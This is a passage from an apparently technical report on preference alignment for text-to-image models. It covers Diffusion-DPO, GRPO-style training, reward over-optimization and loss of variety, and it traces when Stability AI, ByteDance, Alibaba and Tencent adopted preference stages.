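| Aesthetic predictor | 86.0% | 74.2% | 68% |
| ImageReward | 87.2% | 78.4% | 65% |
| HPS v2 | 62.0% | 51.6% | 60% |
| CLIP score | 62.0% | 53.2% | 59% |

Diffusion-DPO scored higher than the original model on every scorer. The largest gain was on PickScore, as expected, because PickScore was trained on choices made in the same web app as the training pairs. In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-KTO to both the original model and the released Diffusion-DPO model.

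Ordinary supervised fine-tuning was a strong competitor, however. Diffusion-KTO beat a supervised model 64.8% of the time on ImageReward and 56.4% on the aesthetic predictor. These margins were smaller than its margins against Diffusion-DPO, so Diffusion-DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both measures. Diffusion-DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on PickScore, where Diffusion-KTO beat the supervised model 72.8% of the time. Given these results, a developer could reasonably have doubted whether using rejected pictures was worth the trouble.

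If likes and dislikes are enough to train on, preference data is easier to obtain. Li and colleagues argue that such feedback is abundant on the internet, whereas comparisons between pictures for the same prompt usually have to be collected on purpose. But a like doesn't include an alternative for comparison. A user may have liked a picture because the subject was appealing or the prompt was easy.

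Diffusion-DPO also applies the same label at every noise level. If a user rejected a picture because of a sixth finger, the label is informative late in denoising, when fingers are visible. Early on, the loss still trains the model to denoise the rejected picture badly, even if that picture had the better composition. Liu and colleagues describe several later methods that let preferences vary between steps. Another variant, D3PO, takes its noisy pictures from the model's own sampler instead of adding noise to finished ones. This avoids the approximation but requires generating the pictures.

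### Comparing pictures within a group

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the examples become less relevant as the model improves. Reinforcement learning uses new pictures throughout training, but it needs a way to judge which scores are good. A score of 0.5 may be excellent for a crowded street scene and poor for a portrait of a cat. Black and colleagues therefore compared each score with a running average for the same prompt. This is practical when the prompts cover 45 animals and recur often, but not when hundreds of thousands of prompts each appear once. Fan and colleagues trained an additional network to predict the expected score, but that network can also be wrong.

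Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which language-model researchers developed first, has a simpler solution. The model generates a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt, and training compares each picture's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The number $A_i$, called the advantage, then replaces the reward in an update like DDPO's. Suppose the prompt asks for three apples, the group has four pictures, and a counting program gives 1 to the only correct picture and 0 to the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct picture has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The update makes the correct picture more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

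DDPO's update needs random steps, so Flow-GRPO, the 2025 method that adapted GRPO to flow-matching models, adds noise to their normally deterministic sampler during training. In a flow-matching model, the noisy picture is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$. The usual sampler moves from $t=1$ to $t=0$ in small steps, each of which subtracts $\Delta v$, where $\Delta$ is the step size. The noisy version is

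$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;z.$$

Substituting the definitions shows that $x_t+(1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise $\epsilon$. The extra term removes a little more of this estimated noise to offset the fresh noise $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,z$ that the sampler adds. For small steps the two balance, so the distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. Every step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a known centre, as in DDPO.

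Training with groups requires generating more pictures. With 16 pictures per prompt and 40 denoising steps per picture, each prompt would take 640 steps. Flow-GRPO reduces this to 160 by using only 10 steps per picture during training. The pictures are rougher, but the update depends only on how the pictures in a group compare with each other.

The group comparison has weaknesses of its own. If every picture in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a task that the model gets right 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains no correct picture 85% of the time. When the rewards are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation exaggerates the differences. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The difference of 0.01 may only be an error in the reward model, but it affects training as much as the difference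 between a correct picture and a wrong one.

GRPO works with any reward that can score a finished picture. If the reward comes only from a program that counts objects or reads signs, the training isn't strictly a preference-alignment stage.

Some later methods, including those that Choi and colleagues tested, estimate the likelihood from the finished picture's denoising error instead of adding noise to the sampler. Lee and colleagues had used the same error in 2023. The later methods' success with it suggests that the approximate likelihood was not the main reason reward weighting did poorly. The more likely reason is that it trained the model to imitate even its bad pictures.

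## What goes wrong when an image model is trained against a preference score?

Training an image model against a preference score can raise the score while making the pictures worse, because the training also rewards the scorer's mistakes. It also tends to make the pictures for a prompt look alike, which can happen even if the scorer makes no mistakes. Developers can reduce both problems, but they usually have to accept a lower score or use more computation. Language models have similar problems and received a preference stage anyway, so these problems are a weak explanation for why image models went without one.

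### How a scorer's mistakes become targets

A preference scorer learns from people's comparisons of pictures, nearly all of them made by ordinary generators. These include many pictures with awkward hands but perhaps none in which every surface glows orange. The scorer has no data on how people would rate such a picture, so it may score it far too high. This does little harm while the generator rarely produces such pictures. But training the generator makes high-scoring pictures more common, whether or not people would like them, and the scorer usually stays fixed, so the error remains as those pictures spread.

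Suppose one picture in a thousand has a fault for which the scorer wrongly adds 1.0 to the score. Under the RLHF formula, ideal training with $\beta=1$ raises the share of faulty pictures to 0.3%. With $\beta=0.2$ the share is 13%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 96%.

Scoring models often fail to rate a clean picture above a flawed one. Hong, Kao and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures in which people had judged one picture clean and the other marred by artifacts such as distorted objects (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). ImageReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. The second Human Preference Score (HPS v2) did so in 53%, about the same as guessing, and the LAION aesthetic predictor in only 42%.

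Scorers also misjudge faithfulness, meaning whether a picture matches its prompt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had three people judge the faithfulness of each of 27,500 pictures. For "an apple and a deer", ImageReward gave a higher score to a picture people rejected (1.45) than to one they accepted (0.80). On prompts that specified a number of objects, it ranked an accepted picture above a rejected one about 66% of the time, and PickScore did so 73% of the time. When Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 against such scorers for too long, both faithfulness and image quality declined, especially with the scorers whose scores matched human judgments least.

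### What a gradient adds

A scorer's mistakes are much easier to exploit with its gradient. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to all of them, and we change each by the same tiny amount. The effects mostly cancel if we raise or lower each value at random, but they all add up if we follow the gradient, and the score rises by about $\sqrt{786{,}432}$, or nearly 890, times the typical effect of a random change. A pattern too faint to improve the picture can therefore raise its score considerably.

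Training changes the generator's weights instead of individual pixels, so it can exploit only patterns that the network can produce for many prompts, such as fine texture. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ReFL and DRaFT, which both use the scorer's gradient, often produce over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. That paper was promoting a competing method that doesn't use the gradient, but *FAIL* (2026) reports similar noise, along with oversaturated colours, after its own gradient training on HPSv3.

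The gradient speeds up over-optimization but isn't necessary for it, since methods that use only the score can fail just as badly. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows pictures covered in horizontal and vertical stripes after training with DanceGRPO, a group-comparison method similar to Flow-GRPO. In another experiment, which rewarded rendering text correctly, lettering took up more and more of each picture until the model neglected the rest of the scene. According to the paper, these failures occurred because the limit on how far one update can change the model did not work as intended.

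### Higher scores and worse pictures

Hong and colleagues measured how other qualities change when one score rises. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates pictures token by token instead of by diffusion, on several rewards. GPT-4o then rated the pictures on a separate set of prompts. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Beauty |
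|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS v2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS v2 and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Training on HPS v2 made the pictures more beautiful but less realistic and slightly less faithful. But in the 1-billion-parameter version, the same training raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, perhaps because the smaller model started with more obvious faults. Across the rewards they tried, Hong and colleagues still found duplicated limbs and merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head.

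*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* used DanceGRPO to train FLUX.1 Dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, on a version of HPS and CLIP score. The training improved the model's HPS score, but its score on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, dropped to 0.54. The paper attributes the drop to reward over-optimization.

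An extreme case involves the aesthetic predictor, which scores pictures without using their prompts. In *PRDP* (2024), a model trained with DDPO on this score for 250 epochs, with the names of 45 animals as prompts, produced similar pictures whichever animal the prompt named. A model trained using a method with a KL penalty still drew the right animals.

Human ratings can also fall as training continues. In a study by Xu and colleagues, raters liked the model trained on its own highest-scoring pictures much less after three rounds than after one.

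### Loss of variety

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that a model trained only to maximize its average score does best by always producing the same highest-scoring picture for each prompt, because an average can't exceed its highest value. This is true even if the scorer perfectly reflects what people like, so a better scorer alone wouldn't solve the problem. The proof assumes a model that can learn any distribution, but Jena and colleagues also found severe loss of variety in real models.

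Preference scorers can't detect this because they look at one picture at a time. Researchers instead measure how much the pictures for a prompt differ from each other. One common measure uses DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. It turns each picture into a vector $z$ of length one, and variety is the average distance between pairs of pictures:

$$\text{variety}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-z(x)\cdot z(x')\big]=1-\big\|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\big\|^2.$$

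The result is 0 if all the pictures are identical, and 0.5 if half have one vector and half have another at right angles to it. FID from the original model is less suitable because it also rises if every picture changes style but the set stays just as varied.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, used DreamSim to measure the variety among 64 pictures per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.302 before training and 0.155 after training with Flow-GRPO to a GenEval score of 0.95. On DrawBench, a different set of prompts, variety fell from 0.274 to 0.189. The reward came from an object detector, so a model can lose about half its variety even when the reward doesn't favor a particular style.

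Much of the loss of variety seems to occur early in denoising, when the sampler sets a picture's overall layout. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar fine-tuned a model that generates human faces with DDPO. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring face. When they used the fine-tuned model for some sampling steps and the original for the rest, changes in the noisiest steps had the greatest effect.

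Higher rewards don't always require less variety. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with LOOP, a method that compares each picture with others made for the same prompt. On four animal prompts, LOOP with groups of four pictures achieved higher aesthetic rewards and more variety than PPO. Some of the loss of variety therefore comes from the training algorithm, although four prompts are a small test.

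Less variety also makes a grid of four pictures less useful to users, since four near-copies are little better than one.

### Does preference training cause the glossy style?

Preference training can give an image model a uniform, glossy style. People often choose the more vivid of two pictures, so the scorer learns to reward vivid colour. Training then makes the model's colours more vivid than those in the pictures people compared.

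Hong and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards. HPS v2 led to bright backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while an object detector led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. This is good evidence that the reward can cause the bright, oversaturated style. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* likewise reports exaggerated contrast and excessive stylization after DanceGRPO training.

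However, the same style can have other causes. Ho and Salimans found that strong guidance saturates colours in models with no preference training, and fine-tuning Emu on 2,000 excellent photographs restricted it to more polished pictures. The causes can also reinforce each other. Pick-a-Pic includes choices between pictures made with different amounts of guidance, so a scorer trained on it can learn to reward the look that guidance produces.

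The experiments on rewards can't show how much of a commercial generator's style comes from preference training. Measuring this would require training versions of the same model with and without each suspected cause, then comparing them at the same guidance scale.

### The KL penalty and direct rewards for variety

The KL penalty limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore with Flow-GRPO:

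| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.34 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The penalty preserved about 90% of the gain in PickScore, and ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, was slightly higher. But the penalty's strength is hard to choose. Jena and colleagues tried eight strengths for each combination of model and scorer, and each run took 32 hours of computing on an H100 GPU. The right strength for one model may not work for another. Stable Diffusion XL produced its best pictures at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at higher values.

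The penalty may not need to apply to every picture. *GARDO* (2025) uses disagreement among scorers to identify pictures whose rewards are uncertain. In its tests, penalizing only the roughly 10% with the most uncertain rewards was enough to prevent over-optimization.

A KL penalty does less to preserve variety, because in practice it compares the two models' denoising steps instead of their finished pictures. Passaro and colleagues tested different strengths with RAM, a recent method that estimates likelihood from the denoising error. They also tried adding a reward for each picture's difference from others for the same prompt:

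$$r_{\text{variety}}(x)=-\,z(x)\cdot\mathbb{E}[z(x')].$$

| Training | Variety at a GenEval score of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| None (GenEval score 0.63) | 0.302 |
| RAM, KL strength 1 | 0.163 |
| RAM, KL strength 2 | 0.170 |
| RAM, KL strength 3 | 0.184 |
| RAM, KL strength 4 | Did not reach 0.95 |
| RAM, KL strength 2, with the variety reward | 0.218 |

Strengthening the penalty helped a little, but too strong a penalty kept the model from reaching the target score. The variety reward helped more, and it and similar rewards lengthened each training step by only 3–9%. But even with one of the newest remedies, the model still produced much less varied pictures than before training.

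### Weakening the training afterwards

Developers can also weaken the effects of training when they generate pictures, for example by scaling down a LoRA correction, which requires no extra computation. Jena and colleagues found that this performed well on FID but recovered less of the original range of pictures than some alternatives, especially with Stable Diffusion XL.

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, instead run the original and trained models together and mix their predictions. If both use the same amount of noise, the centre of each denoising step becomes

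$$\mu=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\,\mu_{\mathrm{tuned}}.$$

This approximates a model trained with a KL strength of $\beta/\lambda$. For example, setting $\lambda=0.4$ makes a model trained at $\beta=2{,}000$ behave much like one trained at 5,000. For Stable Diffusion XL, the average PickScore was within about 0.0004 of that of a model actually trained at the target strength, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0014 in the scores. The method avoids repeated training runs but runs both models at every denoising step, which roughly doubles the computation for each picture.

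Jena and colleagues' own remedy, annealed importance guidance, relies mostly on the original model early in denoising and on the trained one later. This protects variety, which depends most on the early steps, while letting the trained model improve the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found the resulting images more varied and better looking than those from the trained model alone.

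*ImageReFL* (2025) reports a less favourable result for this method, which preserved variety but reduced image quality. The paper's alternative also uses the original model for the early steps, but trains the second model specifically for the later ones. In 4,800 votes, 20 participants judged its pictures more varied and more faithful than ReFL's, but found ReFL's more attractive when both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main drawback is having to keep two sets of weights.

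### Stopping early and changing the reward

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *DiT-Air* (2025) reports doing this after HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures. The resulting model reportedly had fewer structural faults than before preference training. But the training score doesn't indicate when to stop. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), it can keep rising late in training while colours become oversaturated and artifacts appear.

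Developers need a check that is independent of the score used in training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) trains on one scorer and tests with ImageReward, but two scorers can make the same mistakes. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) plots FID against ImageReward, but warns that FID needs a set of reference images and doesn't always match human judgement. Having people inspect the pictures is more reliable but slower.

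Training against several rewards at once can help if they have different weaknesses. Hong and colleagues found that adding an object detector to HPS v2 raised realism from 0.47 to 0.57, although the pictures were still oversaturated. A reward aimed at the remaining faults helped more. They used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model, which then judged whether each new picture had artifacts. Combining this reward with HPS v2 raised realism to 0.66 but lowered beauty from 0.65 to 0.58.

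Kim and colleagues made the rewards from existing scorers more conservative. If a picture scores almost as well for "three dogs" as for the actual prompt, "two dogs", their method lowers the picture's reward. They also combined ImageReward with PickScore and, for some kinds of prompt, reduced the reward when the two disagreed. Models trained this way won twice as many human comparisons on faithfulness as models trained on the ordinary scores.

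Changing the update rule can also reduce the influence of small, unreliable score differences. Super-linear advantage shaping does not divide by the spread of scores within each group, and it raises the size of each picture's advantage to a power above one. With a power of two, a score difference of 0.1 has 100 times the influence of a difference of 0.01, instead of 10 times. On FLUX.1 Dev, the method scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO.

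Barceló and colleagues give more specific feedback on the denoising steps. They return a finished picture to an intermediate noise level, generate several new versions from there, and score them. Because the versions share a starting point, differences in their scores reflect only the remaining steps. They report more variety than with DDPO at similar average rewards, but their main tests used a model that generates only faces.

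### The same problem in language models

The developers of InstructGPT expected over-optimization and included a KL penalty to limit it. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed to prevent meaningless high scores and collapse to a single answer, and researchers found both problems in image models. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes image models producing nearly identical characters from similar angles, and cites recent evidence that GRPO also reduces variety in language models.

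The timing also makes it doubtful that over-optimization kept developers from adding a preference stage. The experiments on image models date from 2023 or later, after researchers had begun training these models on preference scores. A developer in 2022 might have expected the problem from work on language models, but would probably also have known about the KL penalty from that work.

The penalty suits diffusion models less well than language models. Jena and colleagues point out that every token in a language model's answer is part of the finished output, so applying the penalty to all of them makes sense. In a diffusion model, a penalty strong enough to preserve variety in the early steps may prevent useful improvements in the later ones. This could have made developers cautious about how much preference training to use, but it would not have stopped them from trying a small amount.

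## When did image generators get a preference stage, and how late was it?

The earliest clear case of a preference-alignment stage in a major image generator is Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI described in March 2024, two years after the InstructGPT paper. By September 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had described such stages for their own generators. Image models got the stage later mainly because strong image models appeared about two years after GPT-3. The time from a strong base model to a published preference stage was about 22 months for language and 19 months for images. This comparison favors image models, since the stage in Stable Diffusion 3 was small.

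### Stable Diffusion 3

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that Stability AI used Diffusion-DPO for Stable Diffusion 3, as Liu and colleagues also say in their survey. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, which first went online in November 2023. Two of them, Rafael Rafailov and Stefano Ermon, had also worked on the original DPO paper six months earlier. Stability AI's paper followed four months after the Diffusion-DPO paper, so the company adopted the method quickly.

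Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO to the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model. It trained only LoRA corrections of rank 128. For a 2,400 × 2,400 weight matrix, such a correction has about 11% as many weights as the matrix. Training took 4,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, less than 1% of the 500,000 pretraining steps in the same paper's study of model size. The description of the DPO training doesn't identify the preference pairs, so Stability AI may have collected new judgements or used an open dataset.

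On GenEval, the larger model improved at most tasks but got worse at placing objects:

| GenEval task, 512 × 512 pixels | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Counting | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Colours | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Position | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.71 |

People also preferred the DPO versions of both models, for faithfulness and for general quality. The study used 128 prompts with about three voters each, or roughly 384 votes per comparison. That gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and somewhat more if people tend to agree about the same pair of pictures. The sample is large enough to detect a clear preference but not to measure its size precisely.

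On GenEval, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 without DPO and DALL·E 3 scored 0.67, so DPO widened a narrow lead that the model already had. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the DPO step when they call it pivotal to the model's lead over other generators, including DALL·E 3, on tests such as GenEval. The Stability AI team presented the experiment more modestly, as a check that their model was "also amenable to preference optimization".

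Other changes in the same paper helped about as much or more. Replacing half of the original captions with synthetic ones raised a smaller model's GenEval score from 0.43 to 0.50. Increasing the network's depth from 30 to 38, which roughly doubled its size, raised the score from 0.64 to 0.68. The team also found that models with a lower denoising loss on images outside the training set tended to do better on GenEval and with human raters, and they saw no sign that the benefits of scale were running out. (Jeong and colleagues' finding that counting got worse as the loss fell concerned further training of one model, so the two results can both be true.)

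OpenAI found something quite different with InstructGPT, where preference training and demonstrations together made up for a more than hundredfold difference in model size. The comparison is rough because GenEval doesn't measure overall preference. Still, a company that could reliably get better pictures from a larger model and cleaner captions had less reason to hurry to add a preference stage.

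### Seedream

ByteDance described a much more ambitious stage in *Seedream 2.0* (March 2025). The company first continued training the model on attractive images, including millions that people had picked by hand. It then fine-tuned the model on a smaller set chosen for artistic beauty. This made the pictures more beautiful but less faithful to their prompts, so the team adjusted the mix of training data to limit the damage. After fine-tuning, the team applied RLHF.

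For the RLHF stage, the team gathered a million prompts from training captions and users' requests. Annotators judged pictures from several models, and several versions of ByteDance's own, on qualities such as faithfulness, beauty and the accuracy of lettering. The team trained three reward models on these judgements, one for each of those qualities. All three started from a version of CLIP that handles Chinese and English, and the lettering model was active only when the prompt asked for text.

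ByteDance trained the generator on the gradient of these rewards, much as Xu and colleagues had done with ReFL two years earlier. The team also looked into DPO and DDPO, but judged its own approach efficient and effective for optimizing several rewards at once. It trained the generator jointly with the language model that encodes the prompt, and credits this with large gains in faithfulness and beauty.

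The stage ran in a loop. The team trained the generator against the first reward models, had annotators judge the improved generator's pictures, used those judgements to train a reward model that took the generator's failures into account, and then trained the generator again. Repeating these steps keeps the preference pairs relevant as the generator improves, and gives annotators a chance to reject pictures that exploit the reward model's mistakes before those pictures become common.

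ByteDance describes the preference stage more thoroughly than it documents the results. The RLHF section of *Seedream 2.0* presents some example pictures and shows that all the reward scores rose steadily during training. But reward scores also rise during over-optimization, so the curves don't establish that people liked the pictures more. Elsewhere, ByteDance reports improvements of 30% in aesthetic quality and 5% in faithfulness, but these are for a separate language model that rewrites users' prompts.

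That rewriter had its own preference stage. It produced several versions of a user's prompt, and the generator made a picture from each. The team picked a good picture and a bad one, treated the prompts that produced them as a preference pair, and trained the rewriter with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Since the rewriter is a language model, its output's likelihood is easy to compute. An image company could therefore have used judgements of pictures to improve its product without solving the likelihood problem for diffusion, if it was willing to change only the prompts and not the generator.

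ByteDance changed the reward model a month later. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing CLIP with a vision-language model that answers a question about the picture. The reward is the normalized probability that the model answers "Yes". For example, if it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, and the normalization covers only those two answers, the reward is 0.75. The team tried reward models from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better. The largest had more than twice as many parameters as the largest Stable Diffusion 3, so ByteDance was willing to use a lot of computation just to judge pictures.

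Seedream 3.0 came first on a public leaderboard run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where users choose between pictures without knowing which models made them. Its score of 1158 was one point above GPT-4o's, effectively a tie. The leaderboard compares finished products, and Seedream 3.0 also had about twice as much training data as its predecessor, so the ranking doesn't measure what RLHF contributed.

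*Seedream 4.0* (September 2025) keeps the same order of continued training, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but trains image generation and image editing together. ByteDance says every step improved performance significantly, but it describes the RLHF step in only a few lines and doesn't specify the algorithm.

### Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (August 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on clear, bright and realistic images, followed by a fairly large DPO stage and a small GRPO stage. Alibaba made the DPO stage the larger one because DPO takes less compute to run at scale. The GRPO stage was based on Flow-GRPO, which had appeared only about three months earlier.

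To make the DPO pairs, the team generated several pictures for each prompt from different starting noises, and annotators chose the best and the worst. They could mark the whole set as unsatisfactory, which avoids rewarding the least bad of several bad pictures. Some prompts came with a reference image. If the generated pictures fell far short of it, the annotators marked the worst one as rejected, and the reference image could serve as the preferred one.

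Choosing the best and worst pictures probably makes the labels more reliable. Suppose the quality of a model's pictures for a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two random pictures then differ by about 1.1 on average, and the best and worst of four differ by about 2.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the better picture 76% of the time when the gap is 1.1 and 89% of the time when it is 2.1. However, this method leaves the two middle pictures unused.

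*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a single Tencent network that generates text one token at a time and images by diffusion. It was built from a language model with more than 80 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active for each token. Before generating an image, it can write out its reasoning and a more detailed version of the prompt. The likelihood problem remains because the image still comes from a diffusion process. After supervised fine-tuning, Tencent used DPO and three other methods, MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA.

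| Model | Company | Date of report | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stability AI | March 2024 | DPO on LoRA corrections |
| Seedream 2.0 | ByteDance | March 2025 | Gradient of three CLIP-based reward models |
| Seedream 3.0 | ByteDance | April 2025 | RLHF with a vision-language reward model |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | DPO, then a smaller GRPO stage |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | September 2025 | RLHF, algorithm not specified |
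| HunyuanImage 3.0 (part language model, part diffusion) | Tencent | September 2025 | DPO, MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA |

The companies used different algorithms, including three of the main approaches researchers had developed for diffusion models. They also kept the cheaper techniques that earlier image models had relied on. Stability AI removed images with low aesthetic scores and added synthetic captions. Tencent discarded over half of its initial pool of more than 10 billion images, partly with an aesthetic model based on its artists' criteria for colour, light and composition. ByteDance hand-picked images and rewrote prompts. The separate contribution of preference training is hard to measure from the finished models because the companies added it to all this other work.

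### No stage, or no disclosure?

A company that doesn't mention a preference stage may not have had one, or may have kept it private. This makes it harder to date when image generators adopted the stage, because image companies vary a great deal in how much they publish.

There is reasonable evidence that some models had no preference stage. Rombach and colleagues' paper on latent diffusion and Meta's paper on Emu both describe training in detail, and neither includes a preference stage. Li and colleagues cite the 2023 Stable Diffusion XL paper as an example of single-stage training. Their outside reading is weaker evidence than a description from Stability AI would be, but it fits with the company's presentation of DPO as something new to try on Stable Diffusion 3.

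OpenAI withheld most details of DALL·E 3's training, so the lack of any mention of preferences isn't evidence that the company didn't use them. GPT-4, which expanded users' prompts for DALL·E 3, was trained with RLHF, but it learned from judgements of text, so we can't infer from this how OpenAI trained the image model.

OpenAI describes the image generator in GPT-4o, from March 2025, as autoregressive, unlike the earlier DALL·E models. However OpenAI trained it, it is therefore less relevant to the question of why diffusion models were left without a preference stage.

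Midjourney could have trained on its users' choices from image grids well before Stability AI published its DPO results, but the grids alone are not enough to establish whether it did.

You can't reliably tell how much a company discloses from whether it releases its model's weights. Tencent complains in its report that leading image systems are mostly closed, and cites ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 as an example. But ByteDance has described its preference stage in more detail than Stability AI described the one for Stable Diffusion 3.

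The first preference stage in a major image generator therefore came no later than March 2024. Some company may have added one earlier without publishing it, in which case the delay behind language models was shorter than the public record suggests.

### How long did each field take?

Stable Diffusion 3 came out 24 months after InstructGPT, but good image models also arrived later than good language models. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, and Stable Diffusion was publicly released 27 months later, in August 2022. The gap between the base models is therefore slightly longer than the gap between the preference stages.

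| Starting model | Published preference stage | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Stable Diffusion 3, March 2024 | 19 |
| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion 3, March 2024 | 23 |
| Latent diffusion paper, December 2021 | Stable Diffusion 3, March 2024 | 27 |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Seedream 2.0, March 2025 | 31 |

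How late the preference stage came depends on where we start counting. Stable Diffusion is a natural starting point because it was the first strong image model whose weights anyone could download and train further. But DALL·E 2 was already producing impressive pictures in April 2022, and the latent diffusion paper had described Stable Diffusion's design in December 2021. If we count from that paper, image models took five months longer than language models to get a preference stage.

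The length of the delay depends more on the choice of end point. The DPO stage in Stable Diffusion 3 was a much smaller effort than InstructGPT. Seedream 2.0 is a closer match, with new human judgements, its own reward models and repeated rounds of training. The delay for images is 31 months when measured to Seedream 2.0, nine months longer than for language.

So the late arrival of good base models explains most or possibly all of the delay. It explains all 24 months if Stable Diffusion 3 counts as the equivalent of InstructGPT, and 27 of 36 months if Seedream 2.0 does. But this compares single cases, and a decision at one company could have moved any of these dates by several months. Publication can also lag deployment. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its paid service in January 2022, two months before the paper, and image companies may have had similar lags.

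One objection to treating the two intervals as alike is that image companies should have been faster. OpenAI had to work out the method for InstructGPT, while image companies could read about it in March 2022, five months before Stable Diffusion was released.

The basic method for training language models on human preferences was public before GPT-3. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train agents in video games and simulated robotics. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on people's preferences between pieces of text, and in 2020 it did the same with larger models that summarized Reddit posts. OpenAI turned the method into a training stage for a general-purpose model 22 months after GPT-3.

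Image researchers had the general method too, but they still had to adapt it to diffusion. In both fields, the first experiments came soon after the base model. Lee and colleagues published theirs in February 2023, six months after the release of Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's 2019 work on preferences followed GPT-2 by seven months. The next step took 13 months for images, from Lee and colleagues' paper to the one on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 30 months for language, from the GPT-2 experiments to InstructGPT. Image researchers seem to have benefited from the earlier work on language.

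The comparison is also between a closed language model and an open image model. Preference training came later to open language models. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 without such a stage and added RLHF to the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023. Stable Diffusion 3 followed eight months later. Part of the apparent gap between language and image models may therefore reflect OpenAI's lead over other developers, since it had been working on human feedback for years.

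OpenAI would be the best test of whether image generators lacked a preference stage because strong base models arrived late. It announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, one month after the InstructGPT paper, so it had the method and a strong image model at the same time. If it still trained DALL·E 3 without a preference stage in 2023, the late arrival of base models can't be the reason. But OpenAI hasn't published whether DALL·E 3 had one.

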